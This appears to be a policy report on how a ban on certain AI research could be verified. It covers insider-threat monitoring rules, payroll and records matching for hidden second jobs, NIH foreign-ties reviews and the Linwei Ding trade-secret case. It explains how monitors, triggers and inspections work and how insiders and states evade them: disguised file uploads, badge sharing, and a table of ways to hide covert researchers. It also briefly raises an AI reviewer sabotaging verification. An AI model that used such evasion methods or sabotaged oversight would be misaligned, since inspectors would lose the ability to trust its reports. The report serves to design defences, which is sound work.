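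The technical requirements come from Directive 504 of the Committee on National Security Systems, which sets security policy for the government's most sensitive computer systems. NITTF's *How CNSSD 504 Defines UAM* quotes the directive's definition of user activity monitoring, which is the technical ability to watch and log what a particular person does, at any hour, on every device they use to reach US government information. The monitoring is meant to detect insider threats and support authorised investigations.

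The bulletin requires an agency to be able to record keystrokes, capture screens, collect the full content of applications such as email and chat, and track documents even after someone renames or moves them ("file shadowing"). Its fifth requirement is that analysts can attribute the data to a specific user. The corresponding list in NITTF's *Insider Threat Guide* (2024) has the ability to set alerts instead. An inspector would want both, because an alert from a shared account would not identify the person responsible.

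The bulletin quotes the directive's February 2014 text, but the Department of Defense's current instruction, *The DoD Insider Threat Program* (2024), cites a later version, dated 27 September 2021. The definition seems to have survived, since NIST's entry *user activity monitoring*, taken from a 2022 government glossary, gives it in almost the same words. The directive also requires agencies to keep data for at least five years, according to DTEX, which sells software to meet it. Government Executive (2025) reported that the government was considering shrinking or closing the National Counterintelligence and Security Center, which publishes the guide. The NITTF website still lists training for insider-threat staff in 2026.

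These monitoring requirements apply to classified networks. On unclassified systems, the Department of Defense lets each of its components decide how much to monitor based on its priorities and risks. The requirements cover private contractors only if they handle classified information. They would not cover an AI company's ordinary research network, so a research ban would need its own legal basis for monitoring, and privacy law would affect how much a company could collect.

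Section 7 of the executive order forbids agencies from using these programmes to deter or detect lawful whistleblowing. *Security monitoring policy and processes*, a UK government guide, recommends a written policy that lists both permitted and prohibited uses of monitoring data and names who may see it. A research ban would need both protections, because whistleblowers would be much less likely to come forward if their employer could read their messages to an inspector.

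The US standards also rely on colleagues to report suspicious conduct. Employees with clearances must take insider-threat training within 30 days of starting and every year after. According to the guide, studies of espionage cases found employees who had noticed a colleague's suspicious conduct but mentioned it only after the arrest. Some had thought it unimportant, and others did not want to be known as a snitch or did not know whom to tell.

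### From a log entry to an interview

Suppose a research ban is in force and a company has adopted the US model. One evening, a researcher who works on medical imaging opens the training code of a language-model project. The monitoring software on the computer records the user, the time, the application and the files. The server that stores the code makes its own record, which investigators can compare with the first.

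The software takes no further action unless the event matches a trigger, which NITTF defines as a set of logical statements applied to a stream of data to produce an alert. A trigger might require that a user who is not on a sensitive project's staff list has opened more than 20 of its files within an hour. A single mistaken click would not meet these conditions, but if the staff list were out of date, the software would produce an alert about someone who had transferred to the project last week and opened that many files.

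The alert goes to an analyst for triage, a quick check of whether it is real and whether it matters. The analyst looks for an innocent explanation, such as a new assignment or a colleague's suggestion to reuse a function for loading data, and checks what the researcher did next. Reading the code for ten minutes and closing it is much less worrying than copying it and starting a training run. DTEX now sells AI agents that investigate and summarise alerts, which could help a small team keep up.

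If the explanation is unconvincing, the team may open a preliminary inquiry. It can then check badge logs, personnel records and earlier alerts, and perhaps start recording the researcher's screen. NITTF recommends bringing these sources together in one office, or "hub", because a pattern may not be visible in any single source. The US cybersecurity agency CISA advises companies to draw the reviewing team from several disciplines, according to Covington's *CISA Releases New Guidance on Assembling Multi-Disciplinary Insider Threat Management Teams*. The team would need someone who understands AI research, since a security officer might not know whether the code was relevant to medical imaging.

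An interview may follow. US federal employees usually receive a "Garrity warning", named after a Supreme Court case, when an internal inquiry could lead to criminal charges. Under the typical warning, the interview is voluntary and employees may refuse to answer questions that could incriminate them. The agency will not discipline them solely for refusing, but it may take their silence into account. The warning comes from limits on government employers, so a researcher at a private company could not count on one. If breaking the ban could mean prison, the agreement would need to specify how prosecutors may use what researchers tell their employers.

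The team then closes the case, passes it to personnel staff or refers it to investigators. Section 811 of a 1995 US intelligence law limits that discretion by requiring an agency to tell the FBI immediately about any sign that someone may have disclosed classified information to a foreign power. A research ban would need a similar duty to notify inspectors, because otherwise the employer would decide whether they heard about the medical-imaging researcher.

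Programmes must also document each case and the response to it. Those files might be more useful to an inspector than the raw logs, because they show how many alerts the company closed and why. An inspector would have good reason to visit a company that closed 300 alerts about one project with the same one-line explanation each time.

### Why forbidden research is harder to detect than copied files

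Software can detect the copying of sensitive files fairly easily, because the employer knows which files are sensitive, who may open them and where they may go, and the software can check each event against that list. No such list exists for restricted research. Two researchers might write similar code, run it on the same chips and save similar files. One could be adapting an existing model to read X-rays, which MIRI's draft agreement would allow, while the other tests a way to make all AI training cheaper, which it would prohibit. A keystroke log might contain everything needed to tell the two projects apart, but an expert would still have to understand the code.

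Experts would disagree about some cases. Scher leaves open where the line between permitted and restricted research should fall, and warns that the later effects of research are inherently hard to predict. A change that stops a model from crashing during training might also make training faster. Even a perfect record of the work would not settle whether the researcher had broken the rule or merely fixed a fault.

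Scher separately proposes that high-risk organisations register their research plans with the verifying body in advance, which would give the monitor something to compare the work with. If a project registered as medical imaging began to change how language models learn, an analyst could ask about the mismatch without first deciding whether the change was illegal. The plans would have to be specific, because a plan to "improve model performance" would cover almost anything.

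Monitoring software can also record only what people do on a computer. In May 2025 US authorities arrested an IT specialist from the insider-threat division of the Defense Intelligence Agency, accusing him of trying to pass on handwritten notes drawn from top-secret material. Nextgov's opinion article *From trusted insider to threat* (2025) uses the case to argue that the government should update Directive 504. Better software might reveal unusual reading, but it would still not record a conversation or handwritten notes. Researchers do much of the thinking behind a new training method in conversation or on paper, and they usually need a computer only to test the idea.

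AI systems complicate monitoring further as they take over more of the research. A keystroke log might show a single instruction to an AI agent, followed by hours in which the agent writes code and runs experiments on a remote server. The US rules can be read to cover this, since NITTF's definition of a "user" includes a process acting on a person's behalf. An inspector would need the agent's instructions, code and experiment records as well as the researcher's keystrokes. The agent's records could be more complete than those a human researcher leaves, and Scher expects close monitoring of AI systems to raise fewer moral and legal objections than close monitoring of people.

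### When an inspector has to be convinced

A company whose managers were directing restricted research would want its monitoring software to miss that work, unlike an employer that buys the software to catch thieves. Inspectors therefore could not simply accept the company's word that the software was running, that it covered everyone or that it had found nothing. Scher describes having outside inspectors oversee the monitoring of researchers' devices as new, although parts of the US system closely resemble it.

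Some US agencies use classified networks that another agency runs. The agency that runs the network installs the monitoring software and reports suspicious behaviour to the employees' own agency under a written agreement. The National Insider Threat Task Force (NITTF) advises giving that agency as much direct access to the monitoring results as possible, because it knows its own staff best. Treaty inspectors would also depend on someone else's network, but they would know the staff less well and have more reason to doubt the operator.

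Inspectors could avoid that dependence by supplying the software themselves. But a program that reads every keystroke at a leading AI company would be very useful to a spy, so the company would have good reason to refuse one from a body that included a rival state. A workable compromise might be software whose code both sides have examined, that the company installs while inspectors watch, and that neither side can change alone.

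Inspectors and the company would also have to agree on who controls the monitoring software's settings. At the Department of Defense, the insider-threat team controls the monitoring tools in consultation with the chief information officer. The National Insider Threat Task Force advises hiding the detailed trigger rules from IT staff, who install the software but also have some of the widest access to data. Under a research ban, inspectors would want to hide the rules from the company's managers for the same reason. But the company would want to see them to check that the inspectors were not searching for its trade secrets.

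To know that the software runs on every device, an inspector needs a reliable list of devices. The inspector can check the company's own list against purchase records and the machines that appear on the network. The company could also set its code servers and chip clusters to refuse any computer that cannot prove it is running the agreed software. Many modern computers contain a security chip that can sign a report of what started up on the machine. An unmonitored laptop would then be of little use for large experiments on the company's chips, although it could still run small ones by itself.

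Random checks would add assurance. Suppose a company has 1,000 computers and has left the software off 20 of them. An inspector who examines 100 at random has about an 88 percent chance of finding at least one of the 20, compared with about a one-in-three chance if the inspector examines only 20. These figures assume that the inspector chooses from all the machines in the building, because a sample drawn from the company's list would miss any computer not on it.

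According to the guide, even US agencies have difficulty installing monitoring software on some parts of their networks, especially sensitive mission systems and those used for special access programmes, which have extra secrecy rules. Agencies make up for these gaps with additional local checks. An AI company might ask for similar exceptions for its most secret projects, which are the ones an inspector would most want to see.

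A company could try to edit its monitoring logs before an inspection. To make such edits detectable, it could calculate a short code, called a hash, from each day's log and send the code to the inspectors that evening. The code would not reveal the log's contents, but any later change to the log would produce a different code. Scher suggests a related measure for research code, a cryptographically signed ledger that inspectors can audit later. Both methods reveal later editing but can't show that the original record was complete.

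The rules for US defence contractors are the closest precedent for outside oversight. *§ 117.7 Procedures*, in the Code of Federal Regulations, requires a private company with access to classified information to appoint a senior official to run an insider-threat programme. Government reviewers may arrive unannounced and examine any area under the company's control. During official reviews and investigations, the company must arrange private interviews with employees and provide relevant security, computer and personnel records on request. It must also inspect itself every year, and a senior manager must certify the result in writing.

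The Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency (DCSA), which assesses these programmes, is also working on a way to judge how well developed they are. DCSA's *Insider Threat* page lists user activity monitoring as one of the five areas the agency will consider. An agreement could adopt much of this system, but the contractor and the reviewers in it both want to protect the same government's secrets, whereas a treaty inspector might come from the country that the company most wants to keep out.

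A complete record of keystrokes and screens would contain trade secrets such as unreleased results and training methods, along with passwords and private conversations. US agencies give monitoring data the same classification as the most sensitive material in it. An AI company would have to protect its monitoring records as carefully as its models, because a thief who reached them would find years of research in one place. DTEX replaces names, email addresses and device names with codes, which gives employees some privacy but does not protect trade secrets, because a training method is just as valuable without its inventor's name.

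Scher suggests having an AI system examine code, experiment logs and research documents on the company's premises, so that the raw data could stay there. The system would report only findings relevant to the ban, such as a new training algorithm in a piece of code. A person would look at the underlying material only when a finding warranted it. Programmers already use AI tools to search code for bugs and security flaws, and Scher thinks some of those tools could be adapted.

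With automated analysis, inspectors would need to check that the review happened every time it should have, on the real code. They would also need to check that the AI reviewer was competent, that nobody could trick it and that it was not trying to sabotage verification. Inspectors could test for some of these failures by planting harmless examples that resemble restricted research and seeing whether the system reports them. They could trust a report with no findings much more if the system had just passed such a test.

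Some disclosure would remain unavoidable, because a human expert would have to examine any new algorithm that the system flags and the company insists is permitted. The company would want a record of everything that expert opened. Monitoring products can already provide such a record. Everfox advertises unalterable logs of what its software's operators do, and NITTF describes agencies that have supervisors, colleagues or outside staff review their analysts' work. Scher warns that governments could misuse verification tools for political repression or to suppress legitimate research, so records of inspectors' searches would protect employees too.

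### Monitoring inside AI companies

Leading AI companies already monitor their staff to protect their own secrets, but they have disclosed few details. Constantin reports that Anthropic mentioned "insider-risk monitoring" to the Financial Times in November 2026. That could mean anything from alerts about large downloads to full recording of screens and keystrokes, and the statement does not show which devices the monitoring covers or who reviews any alerts.

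Before its stock-market listing that month, Anthropic told investors that people had sought jobs there under false identities and that it expected more attempts. It also warned that foreign states and competitors could pressure its employees. In August 2025, OpenAI hired Aristedes Mahairas, who spent nearly 24 years at the FBI, to run its corporate security. Both companies therefore have a commercial reason to pay for monitoring, with or without a research ban.

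No general US rule specifies how much companies should record on unclassified systems. CISA offers voluntary guidance, and Infosecurity Magazine's *CISA Updates Insider Threat Guide* describes a September 2026 revision that covers workplace violence as well as data theft. Each company can choose its own tools and keep that choice private. Before inspectors could rely on monitoring software, each company would have to tell them in confidence which tools it runs, on which devices, and how long it keeps the records.

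## Employer records: how companies find secret second jobs

Monitoring software records what a researcher does on a work computer, but not what they do on another employer's laptop. Companies that suspect a secret second job look for signs such as a second salary, missing hours or the employee's name on someone else's paper. Scher suggests using the same methods to find researchers who split their time between a declared company and a covert project.

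### Why employers look, and what staff must disclose

Employers' first concern about secret second jobs is time. *How to Spot Polygamous Working* (Kimbell, 2026) reports on a conference talk by Emma Cathcart and Mark Squibbs, who investigate fraud for English councils. "Polygamous working" is the British term for secretly holding several full-time jobs with overlapping hours, which Americans usually call "overemployment". Cathcart distinguishes it from ordinary moonlighting.

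Outside interests can also affect decisions at work and lead people to leak secrets. The National Fraud Initiative's case studies include a council employee who saw companies' bids for contracts and passed information to her husband, who then undercut them. The US National Institutes of Health (NIH), which funds medical research at universities, describes a scientist who sent confidential grant applications to scientists in China after signing a promise not to share them.

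An inspector enforcing a research ban, unlike an employer, would mainly be concerned with whether a second job involves banned research. A researcher who secretly teaches evening classes may break the employer's rules but does not break the ban. Advising a covert project would break it, even if the work takes an hour a week and the researcher may never neglect the day job.

Most British councils require staff to declare second jobs, and some require permission in advance, according to HRreview's *Council workers who work from home caught with second jobs*. SHRM, an association for personnel managers, warns that deliberately hiding a second full-time job can amount to fraud in Britain. Employers cannot always forbid outside work, because some laws protect what people do off duty.

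A duty to disclose makes cases easier to prove. Squibbs described the prosecution of Bryn Howells, a property specialist who held up to four public-sector jobs at once, with 148 contracted hours a week. Howells said he had not read his contracts closely and that his false declarations were an oversight. A jury convicted him on nine counts, and the judge sentenced him to three years in prison. By April 2026 he was appealing. Cathcart now advises employers to ask for a yes-or-no answer on whether a person has another job and, if the answer is yes, to ask who it is for and how many hours it takes.

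A research ban could require high-risk researchers to answer the same question every year. Someone working for a covert project would probably lie, but an inspector could prove the lie by showing that the other job existed. That may be easier than proving that the work was restricted research.

### Matching payrolls

The best-documented method is to compare payrolls. Britain's National Fraud Initiative (NFI) began in 1993, when 13 London councils compared housing benefit records with student awards. The NFI now receives data from more than 1,100 organisations, according to the Public Sector Fraud Authority's *National Fraud Initiative Report 2022–2024*. Every two years, these organisations upload payrolls and other records to a secure website. The system looks for people who appear in more than one file and sends each match to their employers, who investigate. Under the rules, no one may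 assume fraud before an investigation is complete.

Between April 2022 and March 2024, 38 employees in England resigned or lost their jobs after payroll matches, up from 19 in the previous two years. The Cabinet Office counted 301 cases across the United Kingdom since 2016, according to the BBC's *'I was pursued for fraud for having two council jobs at once'*. The matching scheme is cheap to join, and a London council paid £4,120 to take part in the 2022–23 exercise.

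Most matches are harmless. Avon Fire & Rescue Service (2024) received four payroll matches and closed them all without finding a problem. SPT, a Scottish transport body, received eight and found no error or fraud. Northamptonshire Police (2024) reviewed 200 items, including payroll and supplier payments, and found no fraud, though two items needed action. Cathcart's unit reviewed more than 13,000 matches of all kinds in the 2024–25 exercise, one of which exposed Howells.

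Some innocent explanations are hard to guess from the data. One person appeared to have full-time jobs at two councils but had never started the second job. The second council had put them on the payroll after offering them the job, and they had not queried the payments, which came to about £30,000. Another person did have two full-time jobs, one on weekdays and the other at nights and weekends. The hours did not overlap, but neither employer knew about the other job. This employee resigned from one job and received a final written warning in the other.

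An investigator needs to know when the person worked each job to tell such cases apart. When a match suggested that one of its porters on a London housing estate also worked for another council through an agency, the City of London Corporation obtained his timesheets from that council and compared dates and hours. He was regularly working six or seven days a week for the Corporation and substantial full-time hours for the other council. An inspector would need the same cooperation from the second employer, which a covert project would not give.

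The number of cases found depends heavily on which employers' records are included. In one pilot, the National Fraud Initiative combined the payrolls of 22 London councils with records from four agencies and similar suppliers of temporary staff. By 16 September 2024 the councils had dismissed 22 people, more than half the number for all of England in the previous two-year report. In Scotland, 127 public bodies had to take part in the 2024–25 exercise. It found only two people with two full-time jobs and three more possible cases, according to Audit Scotland's *The National Fraud Initiative in Scotland 2026* (2026). It also found three people who had worked in a second job while on sick leave from the first.

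### A civil servant with five jobs

Payroll matching can catch people whom managers have missed for years. *Fraudster who juggled health civil servant roles faces jail* (Allingham and Reynolds, 2026) reports that a London jury convicted Kashim Chowdhury of nine counts of fraud in November 2026. Between February 2020 and September 2023 he earned almost £350,000 from eight public employers, and at one point he held five full-time jobs. Prosecutors said his contracts added up to 183 hours a week, more than the 168 hours in a week, according to Human Resources Director's *Work From Home in the spotlight as civil servant accused* (2026). By their account, he said he had to work from home to care for his mother, and when the work became too much he took sick leave from some jobs while continuing in others.

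He once used a Defra (environment department) email address to join a video call with his manager at the UK Health Security Agency, and suggested it might be an old account. According to the prosecution, the case began when the NFI alerted Defra.

The NFI's national report describes an unnamed Defra employee, possibly the same man, who worked for three government departments. He held two security clearances with different departments at the same time, and neither the departments nor the vetting team knew. A simple payroll comparison found what the vetting had missed, although clearance is supposed to include a close look at a person's life. References also failed in the Howells case, because some of the councils that employed him had given one another references for him.

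Payroll matching is slow, however. The NFI collected data in October 2020 and released matches the following January, then did the same two years later. Someone who took a second job in November 2020 would not have appeared in the national exercise until January 2023. Inspectors would want to match payrolls every month, and the technology exists. The NFI's FraudHub service lets groups of public bodies compare their records regularly. Another service, which costs about £1.10 a search, checks applicants before they receive a job or benefit.

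### Equifax searches its own staff

The credit bureau Equifax could look for second jobs more easily than most employers because it sells access to employment records. Its product The Work Number covers about 105 million US workers, according to Tech.co's *Equifax Fires 24 Employees for Working a Second Job*. In 2022 Equifax searched the histories of more than 1,000 of its employees and contractors for periods when another company was also paying them. It found 25 people with a second job and dismissed 24 of them.

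That is at most 2.5 percent of the people searched. According to a spokesperson quoted in Tech Newsday's *Equifax fires 24 for overemployment* (2022), the investigation covered employees whom Equifax already suspected of holding two full-time jobs, so the rate for the whole company may have been lower. Equifax also reportedly flagged 283 contractors, but it is unclear what happened to them.

Equifax needed evidence beyond its own database. The investigation took months, according to Gizmodo's *Equifax Wages War on Employees Working Second Jobs*. Bienasz's *Equifax Used Its Own Technology to Find — and Fire — 24 Workers* reports that the company also talked to managers and checked remote-login records. One dismissed employee said he had not known about the code of conduct when he took the second job, and a current employee objected to the company using the database to spy on its own staff.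 AI researchers would probably raise the same objection if a government searched their records without suspecting anyone in particular.

### Tax and social-security records

A tax authority can see employers that have never joined a matching scheme, because employers have to report the wages they pay. It may also see freelance income that is not on any payroll. Britain's tax authority can detect when someone has several incomes, but it concentrates on whether people pay the right tax, according to Digitpatrox's *Why they are a problem for the public sector*, a copy of a BBC article. The NFI receives tax data but uses it to check benefits, council tax and housing.

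Annual income figures can wrongly suggest a secret second job. A person who changes jobs in June has two employers in the same tax year without working for both at once. A late bonus, a lecture fee or employer-approved consulting work can also look like a hidden job. An inspector would need monthly figures and a list of approved outside work to distinguish these cases from an undisclosed job.

Agencies also have to share the data properly. The US tax and social-security agencies had agreed to exchange wage data, but GAO found that they had not set goals for the exchange, clearly defined the data or done the monitoring they had agreed on. Rival governments would probably have more trouble sharing data than these two agencies of the same government did.

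### Logins, badges, devices and calendars

A company can look for missing work hours in its own records without help from another employer. Equifax tagged employees who used its virtual private network (VPN), an encrypted connection to internal systems, for less than 13 hours a week, about a third of a 40-hour week. Low use could mean that someone was working elsewhere, was on leave, or used programs that did not need the VPN. AI researchers might also look suspicious because their experiments can run for days on a remote cluster while they read papers.

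Badge logs can reveal repeated absences, or visits too short for a day's work. Working from home, conferences, illness and walking in behind a colleague all produce the same gaps. A complete log doesn't prove attendance, because a colleague can scan the card, as prosecutors said one did for Linwei Ding, a Google engineer who was in China at the time. Comparing the badge log with activity on the person's work computer would make this harder, especially if the computer never leaves the building.

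Device activity gives a more detailed picture of the day, but keyboard and mouse use is a poor measure of research. The BBC interviewed a man it called Paul, who had held two council jobs. According to Briefly's automated summary of the interview, an employer monitored his cursor movements and ended his contract after he had worked both jobs for 18 months. A council questioned Paul on suspicion of fraud but did not pursue the case. A still cursor could mean that someone is using another laptop, or that they are thinking, talking to a colleague or waiting for an AI agent to finish.

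Calendars can show when two jobs conflict. An employee who declines every meeting on Tuesday mornings may have a standing meeting at another job, but could also have a medical appointment or a child to take to school. Equifax suspected some people of joining its interviews from other employers' premises. Howells gave each of his employers timesheets showing nine-to-five days, which looked normal until investigators compared them.

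Cathcart lists behavioural warning signs, including vague answers about workload, unexplained gaps in output and reluctance to come into the office. She says they justify a conversation but do not prove wrongdoing. Illness or caring for a relative can cause all of them, and Chowdhury used both as cover. Gaps in output may become less common as AI agents take over more of the work, because a person could satisfy two employers with fewer hours of their own.

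### Profiles, companies, patents and papers

Some people with outside work leave public evidence of it. A professional profile may list a second employer, although many people forget to update theirs after leaving a job. A company register lists directors, but the company may be dormant or the role may take only a few hours a year. A National Fraud Initiative (NFI) comparison of hospital payrolls with the British company register found an IT manager who was the only director of two undeclared companies. He had filed accounts stating that neither company traded, while using them to send his employer £674,000 in false invoices. He received a prison sentence of five years and four months.

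Patents and papers are more useful for checking on researchers, because they can link a person to a subject as well as an institution. Both may be published long after the work was done, so a new paper with an old affiliation may describe research that ended before the author changed jobs. Universities also give visiting or honorary titles that involve little work. An inspector would have to ask when the work took place, who paid for it and whether the employer knew.

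### The NIH search for undisclosed foreign posts

The closest precedent for finding hidden research work is a series of reviews by the National Institutes of Health (NIH), which requires the scientists it funds to disclose foreign positions and funding. In July 2018, NIH began contacting universities and other research institutions about scientists it suspected of hiding such ties. The institutions then investigated, and NIH could seek repayment or ask for changes to a grant.

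*Brief Summary of NIH Foreign Interference Cases* (Valdez, Runko and colleagues, 2026) reports allegations against 721 scientists since 2017. By 12 June 2026, NIH had contacted institutions about 273 cases. China was the country of concern in 243 of them.

| How the case came to light | Cases | Contacted 2018–2019 | Contacted 2020–2026 | Serious violation | Dismissed or resigned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
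| NIH staff found discrepancies | 135 | 96 | 39 | 110 | 47 |
| Self-disclosure | 85 | 20 | 65 | 75 | 46 |
| FBI referral | 53 | 42 | 11 | 51 | 29 |
| Total | 273 | 158 | 115 | 236 | 122 |

In about half the cases, NIH staff had noticed that grant documents did not match published material. Scientists want credit for their work, and a paper often names the institutions and funders behind it. A reviewer can compare those names with the disclosures in a grant application without searching the scientist's computer.

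Undisclosed affiliations were the most common problem, with 238 cases, followed by undisclosed grant support with 197 and undisclosed awards from talent programmes with 140. Talent programmes recruit scientists to work for or with a foreign country. Many scientists had more than one of these problems. Institutions removed 179 scientists from NIH grants, a count that includes those who left their jobs. The government recovered, or reached agreements to recover, $39.6 million across 55 cases.

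Only three cases led to criminal convictions, including that of Charles Lieber at Harvard. Universities handled most of the others quietly, and Hou's *More Scientists Dismissed for Undisclosed Foreign Ties, Says NIH* describes institutions dismissing people and refunding grant money. According to Inside Higher Ed, Michael Lauer, who led NIH's work on outside research grants, said early in the campaign that more academics had lost their jobs than the five whose cases were public. Some university officials told him they were shocked by what they learned about their own staff. A research ban enforced in the same way could end many careers without a trial or any public account of the evidence.

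Critics argued that the reviews harmed honest scientists and discouraged legitimate work with China. JD Supra's *NIH Disavows China Initiative, Offers 'Trusted Asians' Support But Cases, Questions Linger* (2024) reported concern about their effect on the research community. At the time, 61 cases were unresolved, nearly a quarter of those opened since 2018. By June 2026 the number had fallen to 26.

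NIH distanced itself from the China Initiative, a Justice Department campaign against Chinese economic espionage that ended in 2022, and expressed support for Asian scientists. In 2020 Lauer defended the pattern of NIH's cases, telling the journal Science that it was "not surprising" that 82 percent of the scientists under investigation were Asian, because Chinese recruitment programmes targeted Asian scientists. Valdez and colleagues give the same explanation for the later figures, in which 202 of the 273 scientists (74 percent) reported that they were Asian. Valdez and colleagues also report at least one serious violation in 86 percent of cases and no violation in 10 cases (just under 4 percent).

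Those figures are a good answer to the charge that NIH contacted universities without evidence, but a weaker answer to the charge of unfairness. A "serious violation" here means hiding a grant, award, patent or financial interest, not giving away secrets. NIH's policy also did not address non-financial conflicts such as foreign affiliations, according to EPTA's *Federal Research*, a summary of GAO's testimony to Congress. And the figures cannot include scientists who did nothing wrong but gave up foreign collaborations because they feared an investigation.

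NIH calculated the 86 percent after dropping or setting aside 448 of the 721 allegations, and those 721 covered only a small part of the scientists it funds. The figure is therefore not the share of scientists with hidden foreign ties. A search of every AI researcher's affiliations would cover a much higher proportion of innocent people, so a much larger share of its leads would be false alarms.

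Self-disclosure rose from 20 cases in 2018–2019 to 65 in the following years, while the other two sources declined. Some institutions, such as Moffitt Cancer Center in Florida, brought cases to NIH themselves. A research ban could also encourage self-disclosure by letting people declare existing outside work before enforcement begins. This would appeal less to someone already doing restricted research, because declaring it might mean confessing to a crime.

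### Workers under false identities

All these checks work only if the records belong to the person doing the work. Someone who takes a job under a stolen identity can pass because the employer searches the records of the identity's real owner. North Korean IT workers have used stolen identities to get remote jobs at Western companies, sometimes with an accomplice who keeps the employer's laptop at a local address. The warning about false identities that Constantin quotes from Anthropic's 2026 securities filing does not mention North Korea or whether any applicant succeeded.

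Records can sometimes expose a false identity. A National Fraud Initiative check at a British housing association found that an employee's National Insurance number, which links a worker to tax and benefit records, failed a validity test. The tax authority confirmed that the number was real but belonged to someone else. In another case, a man used his son's name and number to get a job he wanted to hide. Investigators proved it by showing his employers a photograph of him.

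Forged documents are harder to catch. A council in Coventry followed its vetting procedures when it hired a care assistant who had a forged letter from the immigration authorities, but its normal checks could not have detected the forgery. A foreign intelligence service could instead supply genuine documents in a false name, or recruit someone with a real identity and a clean record.

In-person work would help expose impostors more than another database search. A remote impostor can send someone else to an interview and keep the camera off by always claiming it is broken, but would have trouble working in a secure room every day. A fingerprint reader would confirm that the same person returned each morning, but not that the person's original documents were genuine.

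### What remains when a state hides the project

Employers' success in finding second jobs depends heavily on the other employer behaving normally. Councils paid Chowdhury and Howells through normal payrolls, and many of the scientists NIH investigated had foreign ties that appeared in published work. A government running a covert AI project could avoid leaving most of these traces.

| Signal | What makes it appear | How a state could avoid it |
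|---|---|---|
| Payroll or employment record | The second employer reports the person's pay | Pay in cash, through a front company or not at all |
| Tax or social-security record | The authority records the income | Exempt the project or alter the record |
| Remote logins and network activity | The person neglects one employer's systems or uses them to contact the other | Supply separate devices and communicate after hours |
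| Badge log | The person misses time at the declared workplace | Schedule the work for evenings, weekends and holidays |
| Device activity | The work computer sits idle for long periods | Ask only for advice that takes little time |
| Calendar | Both employers need the person at the same hour | Fit meetings around the day job |
| Profiles, patents and papers | The person or project wants public credit | Forbid publication and provide a cover job |

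The signals most likely to survive come from the limits on a person's time. Even a state cannot make a researcher work full-time in two places during the same office hours. If the covert project needs hands-on work every day, the researcher will have to miss work, use up holiday or become exhausted. Badge and login records could reveal this if inspectors receive the originals, but they would reveal little about someone who advises the project for two hours on a Sunday.

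Some of the people a project tries to recruit may also refuse and report it. Half of the NIH cases came from self-disclosure or the FBI rather than the agency's own comparison of documents. Scher suggests that intelligence agencies might also detect hiring through financial records. Public sources are more useful against people who break the ban openly. Scher expects that some might publish their results or organise events for ideological reasons, and notes that the International Atomic Energy Agency already studies scientific literature for signs of undeclared nuclear work.

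A state could also hire the researcher full time, so that there is no second job to find. Inspectors would then have to look for experts who had left declared companies and had no visible employer, or whose new job produced no visible work. People who had retired, fallen ill, taken parental leave or joined a start-up that had not announced a product would look much the same. Inspectors could check these cases by hand if only a few thousand people had the relevant skills. They would still find it difficult to distinguish a cover job at a real ministry or university from honest work.

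Law and geography limit payroll matching even when nobody is trying to defeat it. Audit Scotland asked housing associations to join a voluntary pilot, but too few agreed because of concerns about sharing data with private companies elsewhere in the United Kingdom. The Scottish government decided it did not have enough justification to compel them. AI companies would have stronger reasons to refuse, since a list of their researchers and salaries would be valuable to competitors and foreign recruiters. A treaty would need to compel them to take part and provide a way to compare records across borders, perhaps through a trusted computer that returns only the matches.

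An inspector who found an overlapping salary or a pattern of absences would still need evidence from the second workplace to know what the researcher did there. A search that found nothing would show only that no participating employer had reported paying that person under that name.

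## Case reports: leaks and hidden work despite workplace controls

A Google engineer took undisclosed posts at two Chinese AI companies while copying Google's trade secrets, and Google did not find out for 19 months. The company had badge readers, cameras, software that monitored file transfers and a contract that barred competing work. His case and five others show how insiders have got past controls like those Scher proposes, and what eventually exposed them. Courts have convicted some of these people, but the public account of the other cases comes mainly from prosecutors.

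### Linwei Ding's hidden posts

Linwei Ding joined Google in 2019 and wrote software that helped AI chips run efficiently in its data centres. In January 2026 a San Francisco jury convicted him of stealing trade secrets about those data centres. Trial evidence showed that he had uploaded more than two thousand pages of confidential information to a personal account, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage*. While still at Google, he discussed becoming chief technology officer of one Chinese start-up and began setting up another, with himself as chief executive. He told potential investors that he could build an AI supercomputer by copying and modifying Google's technology.

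The U.S. Department of Justice's *Superseding Indictment* (2025) describes Google's controls. Employees had to badge in at the front entrance, some floors were open only to certain staff, and cameras covered most building entrances. Google logged file transfers and let only recognised devices onto its network. It also collected badge times and login addresses in one database, which automated tools and analysts checked for suspicious patterns. If someone's badge opened a door in one place while their account logged in from another, the system would alert the security team. Employees who travelled to China automatically lost some of their network access.

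Ding needed the confidential documents for his job, so the limits on who could open them did not stop him. Prosecutors said he copied their contents into a different kind of file on his work laptop before uploading them, which helped him avoid immediate detection. He uploaded more than 1,000 files between 21 May 2022 and 2 May 2023.

Less than a month after the first upload, he received emails about an offer to become chief technology officer of Rongshu, a start-up in Beijing, for about $14,800 a month. From late October 2022 he spent nearly five months in China, where he joined meetings to raise money for Rongshu. By the end of May 2023 he was running his own start-up, Zhisuan. His contract prohibited outside work directly related to Google's business, and he did not tell Google about either company.

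Google's software eventually detected a later set of uploads, which Ding made to a second personal account on 2 December 2023 while he was in China again. An investigator questioned him on 8 December. Ding said he had wanted a record of his own work and had no intention of leaving. He then signed a statement that he had searched his devices and accounts and destroyed any confidential material. The investigator seems to have accepted this without checking his earlier transfers. Ding downloaded the stolen documents to his own computer less than two weeks before he resigned on 26 December, and so after signing the statement.

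Prosecutors said a colleague scanned Ding's badge at his California office on the day of that interview to make it look as if he were at work. The colleague had done the same on 4 and 6 December. If Ding logged in from China on any of those days, Google's system should have detected the mismatch, but the indictment mentions no alert.

Ding was finally exposed when Google learned, on about 29 December, that he had publicly pitched Zhisuan to investors at a conference in Beijing on 24 November. The company suspended his network access, locked his laptop remotely and searched his past activity, where it found the uploads from 2022 and 2023. Its investigators also saw the colleague using Ding's badge on video from the building's entrance. The FBI searched Ding's home on 6 January 2024, the day before he was due to fly to Beijing on a one-way ticket.

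Google had recorded the evidence long before anyone looked for it. If the investigator had searched Ding's older transfers on 8 December, the company would have found the main theft three weeks sooner. A body enforcing a research ban could require companies to keep logs for several years, and could treat one confirmed alert as a reason to search a person's whole history. The badge log was misleading until somebody checked it against the camera footage, which quickly settled the question.

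The role of the talk is less encouraging. Ding needed investors, so he had to appear before them as the head of a company. A government funding a covert AI project would not need to send its researchers to a pitching event.

Ding argued at trial that he never used the documents. Bloomberg Government's *Google AI Espionage Trial Ends With Focus on Engineer's Intent* (2026) quotes his lawyer as telling the jury that for months Ding "apparently intended to do stuff that he never actually did." The jury convicted him on seven counts of stealing trade secrets and seven of economic espionage, which requires intent to benefit a foreign government.

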